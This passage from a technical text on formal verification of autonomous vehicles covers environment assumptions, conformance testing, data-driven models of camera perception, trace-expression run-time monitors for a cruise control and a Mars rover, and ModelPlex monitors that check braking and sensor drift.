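where m is the number of trips per driver and r is the correlation between trips by the same driver. With m = 100 and r = 0.1, the 3,000 trips are worth about 275, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 1.1%. The remedy is to record more drivers, since more trips by the same people add little.

Changed conditions can have a larger effect. Suppose none of the 3,000 trips involved an older driver, but older drivers will make a fifth of the trips in operation. Suppose also that they violate the assumption eight times as often as other drivers, which is the ratio reported for wrong-pedal errors in Japan. If p is the rate for other drivers, the overall rate is 0.8p + 0.2 × 8p = 2.4p, and the bound rises to 0.24%.

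That calculation is possible only because somebody had measured the ratio. If 5% of trips will take place on ice and the recordings contain no ice at all, the engineer has to allow for a violation on every icy trip. The bound becomes 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%, almost all of it from the icy trips. Recording another 100,000 trips on dry roads without a violation would hardly change it.

### Replaying recordings through the model

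An assumption about a single reading is easy to check, because a program can search the recording for both pedals pressed at once. Assumptions about sequences need more work. *Conformance testing* replays a recorded trace through the environment model to check whether the model could have produced it. The program lists every state the model could be in, and at each recorded event it replaces them with the states that event can lead to. If the list becomes empty, the model does not allow the trace, and the event just processed is the first one the model could not follow.

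The model for the assumption "never both pedals twice in a row" has two states, depending on whether the last reading contained both pedals. A reading with both pedals moves it from the first state to the second. The second state has no transition for another such reading, so if one comes next, the program reports a violation.

When an assumption concerns a continuous quantity, it helps to know how close the recording came to violating it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues write the RSS rules in *signal temporal logic*, a language for statements about measured signals over time. Each statement gets a score, called its *robustness*, for a given recording. For "the car ahead never brakes harder than 8", the score is the smallest value of 8 minus the measured braking. A recording that peaks at 7.8 scores 0.2, and one that peaks at 8.5 scores −0.5. Scores of 0.2 and 5 both mean that the recording contains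 no violation, but an engineer who sees 0.2 should expect one soon.

A model of physical motion never matches a recording exactly, so the engineer has to allow some tolerance and check that the proven safety margin covers it. If the proof shows that two cars in the model stay at least 2 metres apart, and each real car stays within half a metre of its position in the model, the real gap is at least 1 metre. If the proof shows only that the cars in the model don't touch, the real cars could still collide with the same tolerance.

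Conformance testing can refute the claim that the model contains all real behaviour, R ⊆ M, but no finite set of recordings can prove it. The engineer should also test against recordings that were not used to set the assumptions. Certad and colleagues would have found no violations by replaying their own 328 cases, because they had taken the limit from those cases.

A recording can hide real violations of an assumption or show false ones. Bogdoll and colleagues sampled one frame a second to save computing time, a rate that could miss a half-second press of both pedals. They also found overlapping vehicles, which were errors made by the software that labelled the data. Some of the model's facts may not be in the recording. A pedal log, for example, doesn't show whether `safe` was true, so somebody has to infer this from the positions of the other cars, with further assumptions about their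 brakes.

### Building a model of a camera from data

The doubtful assumption in a system that steers by camera is often about the software that interprets the images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) builds a model of that software's errors from data, proves a property of the model, and then tests whether the model still fits in a new environment.

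The system is modelled as a loop. The camera produces an image, a neural network estimates the system's state from it, a controller chooses an action based on the estimate, and the action changes the true state. The controller and the laws of motion are known, but the relation between the true state and the estimate is unknown because it depends on lighting, noise and whatever else affects the image.

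To build the abstraction, the researchers divide the possible states into a grid of cells. They place the system in each cell many times, count how often the network gives each possible estimate, and turn each count into a range for the true probability. If an estimate appears in 20 of 200 samples, for instance, the standard 95% range is about 6% to 15%, and the method widens it to allow for the number of possible estimates. To find where the system can go next, a program applies the controller and the laws of motion to the corners of each cell and includes every cell between the results. The outcome is an *interval Markov decision process*, a model that gives ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones and leaves some choices completely open.

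**Verification.** A model checker calculates the lowest probability of success that any choice within those ranges allows. If the model contains the real system with confidence 1 − α, and success in the model has probability at least 1 − β, then

Pr over the data [ Pr(a run succeeds) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

This is the form of guarantee that Li and colleagues recommend.

The published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates in one cell but not among the cells, so the experiments' setting of 0.05 gives 95% confidence for each cell separately. In a grid of a thousand cells, some could have wrong ranges. The algorithm also computes ranges only for estimates that occurred. By the 3/n rule, an estimate that never appeared in 200 samples could still have a probability of 1.5%.

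To validate the model in the new environment, the researchers collect fresh pairs of true states and estimates. For each cell, they start from a uniform prior, which treats every list of probabilities for the estimates as equally plausible and gives each possible estimate a weight of 1. They then add the new counts to these weights, so counts of 0, 3, 7, 11 and 7 give weights of 1, 4, 8, 12 and 8. A program draws many lists of probabilities according to the updated weights. The share of lists that fall entirely within the model's ranges is the confidence that the model is valid in that cell. The confidence for the whole system is the median over all cells.

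Their main test was a simulated agent that had to get within 2 units of a waypoint in 100 steps without hitting a barrier. It had its own position but only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's. The model checker guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.69 from the usual starting corner and at least 0.84 from a point much closer to the waypoint. To imitate a new environment, the researchers added a constant error to the estimates and ran the agent 1,000 times in each version.

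| Constant error added | Runs that succeeded | Median confidence in the model |
|---|---|---|
| None (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0.00 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0.00 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0.00 |

In all ten shifted environments the confidence was zero, so the test separated them perfectly from the unshifted ones. But these were easy cases, because an error of 2.45 units puts the point the agent is aiming for outside the 2-unit circle that counts as success. The researchers left out smaller errors because they couldn't be sure whether the model's guarantee still held there. A deployed system is most likely to meet gradual changes of this kind, and the experiment doesn't show how the test handles them.

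The median can also stay high when the model is wrong in nearly half the cells, and those might be the cells next to the barrier. Peper and colleagues chose it because the minimum over all cells drops sharply whenever a few cells have little data. They suggest concentrating future checks on the states that matter most to the proof.

The results depend heavily on the grid. In a separate small test, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.036 with cells 1 unit wide and 0.9998 with cells half as wide. Confidence in the model changed less, from 0.46 to 0.41, with a low of 0.31 in between. The choice of α involves a similar trade-off. Wider ranges are more likely to contain the new environment, but they also include worse cases that the model checker has to account for.

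A second experiment used a real image-reading network on a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The guarantee was 0.9991, but it applied to starting states near the top, with the car already moving at or near full speed. The paper reports no guarantee for a start in the valley, and gives model size as the method's main limitation.

In the unshifted environment, 1,000 runs without a failure show with 99% confidence that the agent succeeds at least 99.5% of the time. The corresponding guarantee from the model checker was 58%. For this one task, the runs are far better evidence than the proof. The advantage of the model is that it needs only data on true states and estimates. An engineer can collect these data with a human at the controls and reuse them for a different controller or requirement, without letting an unproven system drive.

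Earlier methods for modelling perception do not include the validation step. Some, including the aircraft study by Păsăreanu and colleagues, use error rates measured on one set of images. Others, called *perception contracts*, work out how accurate the estimates must be for the proof to hold, then assume they are that accurate. Peper and colleagues write that nobody had investigated how any of these approaches perform on images from a different distribution. Their test needs a batch of labelled data from the new environment, so it can detect a change of city or camera before deployment but not fog that forms during a trip.

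## Generating the environment model and its monitor from one description

A *run-time monitor* is a program that reads the trace of a running system and reports when the trace departs from a description. It can catch an assumption violation that no recording contained, such as the first driver in 3,001 trips to press both pedals. But if different engineers write the environment model and the monitor, the monitor may check assumptions that the proof never used. Ferrando and colleagues reduce this risk by writing the assumptions once and generating both from the same text. They developed the method in two papers from 2018 and one from 2021, with the cruise control as their main example.

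In the car, software called an *abstraction engine* produces the four facts. The monitor receives a copy of each message that adds or removes a fact, and of each action the agent performs. During verification, a generated Java program replaces the road, the sensors and the abstraction engine. Any check with the model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), needs such a replacement because AJPF can check only Java programs and, as Dennis points out, real vehicles contain components in many languages.

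### Trace expressions

The shared text becomes a *trace expression*, a formula that describes a set of event sequences. In the notation below, θ is a type of event and τ is any trace expression.

| Notation | Sequences it describes |
|---|---|
| ε | Only the empty sequence |
| θ : τ | One event of type θ, then a sequence from τ |
| τ₁ · τ₂ | A sequence from τ₁, then one from τ₂ |
| τ₁ ∨ τ₂ | Any sequence from τ₁ or from τ₂ |
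| τ₁ ∧ τ₂ | Any sequence that belongs to both |
| τ₁ \| τ₂ | A sequence from each, interleaved in any order |
| θ ≫ τ | Any sequence whose events of type θ, taken alone, form a sequence from τ |

An expression can refer to itself, which lets a short formula describe an endless run. Write +safe for a message that adds the fact `safe` and −safe for one that removes it. Then

Safe = ((+safe : ε) ∨ (−safe : ε)) · Safe

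allows messages about `safe` to arrive for ever, in any order. Interleaving four such expressions, one for each fact, with a similar one for the agent's actions gives the unstructured abstraction. The engineer adds structure by joining assumptions to it with ∧, so that a sequence must satisfy all of them.

A program runs an expression as a monitor by keeping the current expression as its state and rewriting it after each event. If the current expression is θ : τ and an event of type θ arrives, the new expression is τ. With ∨, at least one side must accept the event, and with ∧, both must. A filter θ ≫ τ ignores events that are not of type θ. If no rule allows the event, the monitor reports a violation.

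Trace expressions can describe some patterns that finite automata and the usual temporal logics cannot. For example, a rover might have to unload exactly as many soil samples as it collected, however many that was. None of the published experiments needs a pattern of this kind.

### Three kinds of constraint

Readers of the 2018 papers found trace expressions promising but hard to write. For the 2021 paper, Ferrando and colleagues therefore designed a small language, EAASL, in which an engineer states assumptions in something close to English. A program then translates them into a trace expression. The language has three kinds of constraint:

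- *When* ties one fact to another for as long as it lasts. If the driver accelerates only when it is safe, `driver_accelerates` can be true only while `safe` is true.
- *Before* concerns only the order in which things first appear. If the wheels must be ready before the rover can report a completed movement, they need to have been ready at some point, but not still be ready.
- *Cause* ties a fact to an action. If the command to open the mast causes the mast to be open, that fact must arrive before the agent does anything else.

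The 2021 specification of the cruise control contains two constraints:

```
when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe
car believes driver_accelerates before believing at_speed_limit
```

These two lines omit the assumption that drivers never press both pedals, although the 2018 experiments used it and the 2021 paper still describes pressing both as a violation. A monitor generated from these lines would not report that violation. The engineer would have to add a third line specifying that when the car believes `driver_accelerates`, it does not believe `driver_brakes`.

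To generate the Java model, the translator lists every combination of facts and deletes those that break a *when* constraint. It writes one branch of code for each remaining combination, and the model checker explores every branch. For a *before* constraint, the translator adds a flag that the earlier fact sets, and blocks any branch that contains the later fact until the flag is set. For a *cause* constraint, it blocks, immediately after the action, every branch that lacks the required fact.

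For the cruise control, these rules allow only 6 of the 16 combinations until the driver has pressed the accelerator, because `at_speed_limit` cannot be true before then. After that, they allow 12.

### Stepping the monitor through a drive

The *when* constraint on the cruise control becomes a trace expression with three states. In state N, `safe` is false. In state S, `safe` is true and the driver is not accelerating. In state A, `safe` is true and the driver is accelerating. With +acc and −acc for messages about `driver_accelerates`, the expressions are

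N = (+safe : S) ∨ ((−safe : ε) ∨ (−acc : ε)) · N

S = (+acc : A) ∨ (−safe : N) ∨ ((+safe : ε) ∨ (−acc : ε)) · S

A = (−acc : S) ∨ ((+safe : ε) ∨ (+acc : ε)) · A

State S accepts all four messages. State N has no rule for +acc, and state A has none for −safe. Here is a short drive that starts in state N:

| Event | State afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| +safe | S | The road ahead is clear |
| +acc | A | The driver accelerates while it is safe |
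| +at_speed_limit | A | The filter ignores this fact |
| −acc | S | The driver releases the pedal |
| −safe | N | A slower car pulls in ahead |
| +acc | Violation | State N has no rule for this event |

The *before* constraint runs in parallel and keeps its own state. It accepts this drive because the driver accelerated before the car reached the speed limit. If the third event had come first, the constraint would have rejected the drive.

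When the monitor finds a violation, it prints the event and the current expression. The expression shows an engineer which events the assumptions allowed at that point.

In the 2021 tests, the monitor took about 0.5 milliseconds on average to intercept and analyse an event from the cruise control, and about 0.68 milliseconds for one from a simulated Mars rover. Neither figure grew over traces of about 500 events, and memory use hardly changed. The theory predicts this, because rewriting never makes these particular expressions longer. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 15 millimetres in half a millisecond, so the monitor adds almost nothing to the delay from the sensors. But these are averages from a PC with a 2.8 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory, and an engineer with a hard deadline would need the worst-case time on the vehicle's own computer.

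### What the assumptions save

All three papers check the liveness property described earlier, that once a car has believed `safe`, it keeps returning to a belief that it is safe or that it is braking. Each paper compares an unstructured model with a structured one. Times are in minutes and seconds.

| Paper | States without assumptions | States with assumptions | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
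| *Recognising Assumption Violations* (2018) | 949 | 355 | 18:55 | 4:45 |
| *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018) | 4,906 | 1,677 | 32:17 | 8:22 |
| *Towards a Holistic Approach* (2021) | 7,378 | 2,947 | 12:07 | 4:33 |

The setups differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row mean much. For example, the unstructured check took about 1.2 seconds per state in the first row and 0.1 seconds in the last. The 2018 papers use the two assumptions of the ten-input model, while the 2021 paper replaces the one about both pedals with the one about reaching the speed limit. Within each row, the assumptions cut the number of states by a factor of between 2.5 and 2.9, and the time by a factor of between 2.7 and 4. These reductions are useful, but half an hour was already an acceptable time, so for this program an engineer could have used the unstructured model and assumed nothing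 about drivers.

Part of the 2021 saving comes from a doubtful assumption. Ferrando and colleagues explain the *before* constraint by saying that a car must have accelerated to reach the speed limit. But the constraint uses `driver_accelerates`, which is true only when the driver presses the pedal, and cruise control is meant to accelerate the car without the driver. If the agent brings the car up to the limit by itself, the monitor reports a violation just as the agent achieves its goal. The assumption does little harm if the trace begins when the driver pulls away from the kerb, since one press of the pedal satisfies it for the rest of the trip, but it is false in ordinary use if the trace begins when the driver switches on the cruise control.

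EAASL already has a more suitable form, which requires the agent to perform an action before it believes a fact. The engineer could require the car to perform `accelerate` before it believes `at_speed_limit`. Both 2018 papers describe this constraint as something to add later. Even this constraint would exclude a car that reaches the limit by rolling downhill.

### A rover that needs its assumptions

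The benefit is larger in the Mars rover example, where Ferrando and colleagues took an existing simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover and gave it an agent that patrols four points, a to d. The agent receives eight facts: whether the wheels, mast and arm are ready (three facts), whether a movement is complete (one), and whether the mast is open, the mast is closed, the arm is open and the arm is closed (four). Each can be true or false, so there are 256 combinations at every step.

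The specification has nine constraints. Three require that the wheels, mast and arm each have been ready before the rover can complete a movement. Two rule out the mast or the arm being open and closed at once, which leaves 144 combinations. The other four require that commands to open or close the mast and arm always work. After a command to open the mast, for example, only 48 combinations remain.

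The property to verify was that whenever the rover believes it is patrolling point a with its mast open and its arm closed, it will eventually believe it is patrolling point b with its mast closed and its arm open. Without the constraints, AJPF ran out of memory and crashed. With them, it explored 10,438 states in 51 seconds and reported that the property holds.

The constraints saved memory and also made the property true. In the unstructured model, the report that the mast has closed may never arrive, so the property is false, and a computer with unlimited memory would have found a counterexample. The proof depends on the assumption that the mast and arm never fail.

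The proof also seems to need the assumption that the report of a completed movement eventually arrives, which none of the nine constraints requires. Without this report, a rover could wait at point a forever and never set off for point b, and that run would refute the property. The generated model may exclude such runs in a way the paper does not describe. Alternatively, the situation that the property starts from may never arise in the model, which would make the proof vacuous. A vacuity check could test the second explanation.

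To test the monitor, the researchers made the mast fail to open after a command. The monitor reported a violation only when the agent issued its next command, which was to turn the wheels. The delay occurred because the *cause* constraint sets no time limit. It requires only that nothing else relevant happen before the expected fact arrives, so the monitor would not have reported the failure while the agent waited. A mast that works but is slow to report can also trigger a false alarm, because some of the agent's plans issue one command straight after another and the report may arrive after the next command.

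### A cruise control that cannot override its driver

The central experiment appears in all three papers and is designed to make a proof depend on a false assumption. The original cruise control overrides a driver who presses the accelerator when it is unsafe to do so, by ignoring the accelerator and braking. Many people think an autonomous vehicle should never override its driver, so Ferrando and colleagues removed both restrictions and repeated the check.

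In the unstructured model, the changed program fails. The counterexample is a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation, so the car never brakes. The same program passes in the structured model because that model assumes drivers never do this. The researchers then connected the program to a motorway simulation and accelerated when it was unsafe. They caused a crash, and the monitor logged a violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration.

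The counterexample from the unstructured model was therefore genuine. An engineer who dismissed it as unrealistic and added the assumption would have obtained a proof that was correct under that assumption, even though the real car could crash. Ferrando and colleagues note that a violation may be harmless, so a report from the monitor does not necessarily mean that a crash is coming.

The experiment shows that the mechanism works on a case built to trigger it. The researchers chose the false assumption, changed the program so that the proof would need it, and then violated it on purpose. They do not report how many false alarms the monitor raises in normal driving, or how long before the crash the violation came. For an assumption like this one, the warning may come too late to help, because the unsafe acceleration that breaks the assumption also causes the crash.

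The property is weaker than a passenger might expect. It is a liveness property, so a car satisfies it even if it brakes an hour after the road becomes unsafe. A car whose brakes have failed also satisfies it, because the agent records the belief that it is braking before it sends the command to brake. The property also applies only if the car has at some point believed it was safe. The researchers added this condition because only the removal of `safe` triggers the agent's braking rule, and say they would have preferred to make the car start in a safe state. Requiring the car to brake within two steps of `safe` becoming false would be more useful.

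Ferrando and colleagues intend the method to work as a loop. The engineer states assumptions, verifies the program against them, and runs the monitor during testing. If the monitor reports a violation, the engineer revises the assumptions, regenerates the model and monitor, and verifies the program again. The researchers expect this to lead eventually to a "safe" abstraction, though tests without violations have the same limits as recordings without violations. Once the system is in use, a violation should instead trigger a response such as handing control to a person.

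In the central experiment, however, revising the assumptions can't resolve the conflict that the loop exposes between obeying the driver and braking when required. If the engineer drops the assumption that the driver never accelerates unsafely, the program fails verification again, as it did in the unstructured model. The engineer then has to let the car override the driver or weaken the requirement, for example by excusing the car from braking while the driver is accelerating.

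### Whether the model and the monitor agree

Writing the assumptions once prevents two engineers from writing down different assumptions. But one translator still produces the Java model and another program interprets the trace expression as a monitor, and their results could differ. Let T be the set of input sequences that the monitor accepts, and E the set that the generated model supplies. The monitor's silence places a drive within the scope of the proof only if

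T ⊆ E

If E contains sequences that T lacks, the monitor raises false alarms about behaviour the checker has already explored. If T contains sequences that E lacks, the monitor can fail to raise an alarm when the car receives inputs that nobody verified.

No proof of this containment exists. All three papers leave it to future work to show that the generated environments behave as the trace expressions specify. The researchers compared unstructured models generated from trace expressions with handwritten ones, and the checker visited the same number of states for both in each comparison (949, 4,906 and 7,378). This is good evidence that the translator handles facts without constraints correctly, but it does not test how the translator handles the assumptions.

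A formula in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* shows how easily that part can go wrong. In that paper, each assumption is a pair of conditions that exclude each other, such as the driver accelerating and the driver braking. Ferrando and colleagues define the permitted combinations S as those in which, for every such pair (B₁, B₂),

B₁ ∈ S ↔ B₂ ∉ S

The double arrow means "if and only if", so exactly one condition in each pair must hold. For the two pedals, this means that the driver is always pressing exactly one of them. For the pair "the driver accelerates" and "it is not safe", it means that the driver accelerates when it is safe and only then. Together, these constraints leave only 4 of the 16 inputs. The driver is either accelerating on a safe road or braking on an unsafe one, and in each case the car may or may not be at the speed limit.

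This model excludes a driver who touches neither pedal on a clear road, which is the only situation in which the cruise control accelerates by itself. A monitor built from the paper's trace expressions would accept such a driver, so T would not be contained in E. The text around the formula speaks only of mutual exclusion, which needs a one-way arrow,

B₁ ∈ S → B₂ ∉ S

and leaves the expected ten inputs. The error may therefore be in the printed formula and not in the software. The published state counts do not show which version the researchers ran.

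The 2021 paper uses a one-way arrow. For each *when* constraint that ties B₁ to B₂, Ferrando and colleagues require

B₁ ∈ S → B₂ ∈ S

which correctly allows a safe road without a driver who accelerates. But the printed rules for *before* constraints leave a smaller gap. Suppose the driver first presses the accelerator and the car reaches the speed limit before the agent takes its next reading. The monitor receives the two messages in the right order and accepts them. The Java model never supplies both facts together as the first sign of acceleration, because it blocks every combination containing `at_speed_limit` until an earlier reading has set the flag. The checker has therefore not explored a reading that the monitor accepts.

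The monitor can also reject behaviour that the model allows, because the model supplies whole sets of facts while the monitor reads messages one at a time. Suppose a lorry pulls out while the driver is accelerating, and the driver lifts their foot before the agent's next reading. In the model, `safe` and `driver_accelerates` can both become false in a single step. Although the agent sees the same thing either way, the monitor accepts the change if the abstraction engine removes `driver_accelerates` first but reports a violation if it removes `safe` first, since state A has no rule for −safe.

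Engineers could find such differences without a general proof. The cruise control has 16³ = 4,096 possible sequences of three readings. A program could send each sequence to the monitor as messages, trying every possible message order, and check whether the Java model can supply the same readings. This would reveal both of the 2021 mismatches. It would not prove that the monitor and the model agree on longer sequences, though for constraints with so few states an engineer could compare their automata completely.

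Reading the generated expressions is not a reliable way to check them. The 2021 paper prints the full trace expression for the rover, and one line of the mast constraint refers to `driver_accelerates` and `safe`, which belong to the cruise control. With the expression as printed, the monitor would reject every message about whether the mast is open or closed once the mast has closed. This looks like a copying mistake made while preparing the paper, but it went unnoticed in an expression of nearly thirty lines.

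### Messages that never arrive

This kind of monitor also relies on receiving every message. If −safe gets lost, the monitor stays in state S and accepts a driver who accelerates into danger. If +safe gets lost, it stays in state N and reports a violation by a careful driver.

Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, deal with lost messages by giving each possible event a probability. In their example, ground control sends a message to a rover on Mars every 30 minutes. While the rover is acting autonomously, the message is a routine ping with probability 0.9, or an order to go to maximum speed (0.05), stop (0.03) or go slowly (0.02). If a message fails to arrive, the monitor keeps all four resulting states with these probabilities. If the next message then tells the rover to keep its current state, the lost message cannot have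 been a ping, because ground control never sends that order to a rover that is acting autonomously. The remaining possible states are maximum speed, stopped and low speed, with probabilities in the ratio 5:3:2.

The monitor can then report how likely the system is to be in a given state, whereas the earlier monitors gave only a yes or no. That estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses, which are further assumptions for an engineer to check. Ancona and colleagues present the theory but do not test it on the cruise control.

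Applying it there would require changing the car's software. The rover can detect a missing message because one is due every half hour. If the car's abstraction engine sends a message only when a fact changes, the monitor can't distinguish a lost message from no change. Sending all four facts at fixed intervals would make a missing message detectable, and the next message to arrive would correct the monitor's state.

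## Monitoring continuous motion against a verified model

Ferrando and colleagues' monitor reads only true-or-false facts. It can report that a driver accelerated when `safe` was false, but not that the brakes slowed the car less than they should have, because it receives no speeds or distances. No one has proved that the monitor matches the environment model, either. ModelPlex (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) deals with both problems. It starts from a model of continuous motion that an engineer has proved safe in differential dynamic logic, and derives a formula about measured positions, speeds and times. It also produces a proof that if the measurements satisfy the formula, the safety result holds for the step just observed.

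The theorem prover is again KeYmaera X. Platzer (2019) reports in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that engineers have also used it on ground robots, railways and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Selvaraj and colleagues proved faulty models safe with the same tool, and a monitor derived from one of those models would have the same fault.

### Checking one step at a time

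Write α for one pass through the model's loop, in which the controller makes a decision and the car then moves until the next decision. The engineer has proved

init → [α\*] safe

which means that every run of the model from a permitted start is safe. Let x stand for the values measured at one moment and x⁺ for the values measured one cycle later. The monitor has to decide whether

⟨α⟩ (x = x⁺)

is true, in other words whether at least one pass through the model leads from the earlier values to the later ones.

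If the first measurement satisfies init, and every pair of successive measurements satisfies this formula, then the latest measured state is safe.

*Proof.* Suppose the model can get from the first measured state to the nth. The formula holds for the next pair of measurements, so one more pass through the model leads from the nth state to the one after it. The model can therefore get from the first state to that one too. By induction, it can reach every measured state, and the engineer has proved that every state the model can reach from a permitted start is safe. ∎

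The containment argument requires R ⊆ M, meaning that the model allows every real trace, and no finite set of recordings can establish this. ModelPlex checks a weaker condition, that the drive in progress has stayed inside M so far. This is enough to apply the proof to that drive, but each new drive needs its own check.

The theorem covers only the measured states. Between two measurements, a car could deviate from the model and return to it, so the monitor guarantees nothing about that interval unless the deviation is bounded. The theorem also requires exact measurements of every quantity that the model changes.

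A computer in a car can't search through all runs of a model ten times a second, so ModelPlex turns the formula into ordinary arithmetic beforehand:

1. *Remove the loop.* The monitor runs once per cycle, so it needs to consider only one pass.
2. *Work through the program.* Each test becomes a condition, each choice becomes an "or", and each arbitrary value becomes "there is some value such that". The solution of the equations of motion replaces the equations themselves.
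3. *Remove "there is some value".* An algorithm finds an equivalent formula that mentions only measured quantities.
4. *Keep what the prover cannot prove.* Any part that is always true needs no monitoring. The rest becomes the monitor.

The third step can be extremely slow, but it happens only once, offline. Evaluating the finished formula takes time proportional to its length. Mitsch and Platzer also show how easily someone could get the formula wrong by writing it by hand. The model sets a clock to zero at the start of each cycle, and the clock runs until the next measurement, but someone might mistakenly require it to read zero at that measurement.

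### Checking decisions and checking motion

Consider a car at distance d from a wall, travelling at speed v. Its controller decides at least every T seconds. The car can accelerate at no more than A, and the model assumes that its brakes always slow it by at least b. The controller may choose anything other than braking only if

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2b

This is the rule of the corrected controller in the earlier obstacle example. At 20 metres per second, with b = 5, A = 2 and T = 0.1, the car needs

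2 + 0.01 + 20.2²/10 ≈ 42.8 metres

Braking from 20 metres per second takes 40 metres, and the other 2.8 metres cover one more cycle before the controller can act again. Because the car needs this margin, a monitor should check more than the safety condition. A monitor that checks whether the car has hit the wall reports a violation only after the crash, and one that checks whether the car can still stop, v² ≤ 2bd, reports a violation only once the car can no longer stop.

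ModelPlex can derive separate checks for the two halves of each pass. Mitsch and Platzer call them the controller monitor and the model monitor.

| | Decision check (controller monitor) | Motion check (model monitor) |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Before the command reaches the engine or brakes | After the car has moved |
| What it tests in the example | Whether at least 42.8 metres remain, unless the command is to brake | Whether speed and distance changed as the model allows, in no more than 0.1 seconds |
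| What a failure indicates | A fault in the control software | A car, road or wall that does not behave as modelled |
| What it protects | The car, from a command that the proof does not cover | The engineer, from relying on a proof that no longer applies |

The decision check lets the car use control software that nobody has verified. If the software issues a command to accelerate with 42 metres left, a small verified program discards the command and brakes. The car needs only 40 metres to stop, so the safety result still holds.

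An engineer can do this check on a neural network in advance. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved a model of single-lane highway driving safe and derived the decision check from it. They then searched for every state in which either of two trained networks would choose an action that fails the check, and found many. They also found that the simulator used for training did not match the written specification. A network with no failing states would not need the decision check on the road. But their model, too, assumes a guaranteed minimum of braking, and analyzing the network cannot show that the road provides it.

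### Weak brakes

Suppose the road allows braking of only 2.5 metres per second squared, and the software does not have this figure. The car is approaching the wall at a constant 20 metres per second.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Decision check | Motion check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 44.8 | 20.00 | Lets the car hold its speed | Passes |
| 0.1 | 42.8 | 20.00 | Requires braking (the exact limit is 42.81) | Passes |
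| 0.2 | 40.8 | 19.75 | Passes, since the command is to brake | Fails: the speed should be 19.5 or less |

The motion check finds the fault at the first opportunity, a tenth of a second after braking begins. By then the car needs 78 metres to stop, but the wall is 40.8 metres away. It hits the wall at about 13.6 metres per second, or 49 km/h. With the brakes assumed in the model, it would have stopped 2.8 metres short.

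The controller met all the proof's requirements, so the decision check never fails. The motion check could not have failed earlier, because a car holding its speed moves the same way on a slippery road as on a dry one. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge the general problem that a deviation the motion check detects "may already have made the system unsafe".

They offer a third check, the prediction monitor, which tests before each decision whether any disturbance up to a stated size could make the next state unsafe. It helps with gusts of wind or an engine that delivers slightly too much power, but it would not save this car. Even if the engineer allows for an acceleration error of 2.5 metres per second squared, the monitor accepts holding speed at 44.8 metres and braking at 42.8. It checks only one cycle ahead, and the condition it protects still assumes full braking in every later cycle.

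The engineer can put the weaker brakes into the model. With b = 2.5, the distance needed before the car may do anything but brake rises to

2 + 0.01 + 20.2²/5 ≈ 83.6 metres

and the car stops in time, at the price of keeping almost twice the distance on dry roads as well. Another possibility is to look for the fault sooner. A car that braked as hard as it could for a tenth of a second while still more than 80 metres away would fail the motion check with enough room to keep braking and stop. Gentle braking would not reveal anything, because this road can deliver up to 2.5 metres per second squared in full. And the test is useful only if the road near the wall is no more slippery than the road where the car tried its brakes.

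*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, a later paper by Mitsch and Platzer (2018), has a theorem for each check. Both say that replacing the command with a verified one after a failed check keeps the system safe, but the theorem for the motion check also assumes that the verified command takes over from the last state that fitted the model. A real car has already left that state, and in the example the controller was already braking, so there was no better command.

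### Noisy sensors and slow drift

The original motion check compares exact numbers, so a real speedometer's measurement error would soon make it fail. The 2018 paper therefore allows for this error. If each reading is within Δ of the truth, the check passes when, under the model, some possible true value within Δ of the first reading could lead to one within Δ of the second. Similarly, the check allows for wheel slip and other disturbances by passing if some disturbance within the stated limit explains the readings.

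A looser check requires a more careful controller. The engineer must prove that the controller's decision is safe for every true value within Δ of the reading, not only for the reading itself. The monitor then only has to check that at least one value in that range fits the model.

Comparing only consecutive readings misses slow drift. In Mitsch and Platzer's example, an aircraft has to avoid another that is assumed to fly at constant speed. Suppose a sensor measures that speed to within 0.1 and gives readings of 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74. Two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2, and consecutive readings here differ by 0.08, so each consecutive pair passes. Yet no constant speed is within 0.1 of both 0.50 and 0.74. Over n steps, pairwise checking can let the true value stray from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1), where Δ is the sensor's maximum error. With this sensor,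 that is 2.2 after ten steps.

Their remedy keeps a running range for the true value and narrows it with each reading.

| Reading | True speeds that fit this reading | True speeds that fit all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.84 | None |

No speed is consistent with all four readings, so the monitor reports a violation. The monitor stores only the two ends of the range of possible speeds. For a quantity that changes, it shifts the range by the amount the model predicts before applying each new reading. As the range narrows, the controller also has fewer possible values to guard against.

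In simulations of a water tank with random sensor errors, 94% of the steps that the monitor passed did fit the model, and the monitor passed 93% of all the steps that fit. The theorem guarantees that the system is safe when the check passes, but not that the check finds every deviation, so the missed deviations do not contradict it. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every simulated step correctly.

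All of this assumes that no reading is wrong by more than Δ. The faulty sensor on Lion Air 610 would have broken that assumption. Mitsch and Platzer leave such faults to other software that compares several sensors and discards outliers.

The looser checks can also be long. For a robot that avoids obstacles, the check that allowed for sensor uncertainty contained 10,980 arithmetic and logical operations and took about half an hour to derive.

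### From the proof to machine code

A correct formula can still go wrong when a computer evaluates it, as Szász and colleagues' networks did when a machine rounded their sums differently. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a chain of proofs from the model down to the instructions that the processor executes:

1. KeYmaera X proves the model safe, and ModelPlex derives the decision check and the motion check from it.
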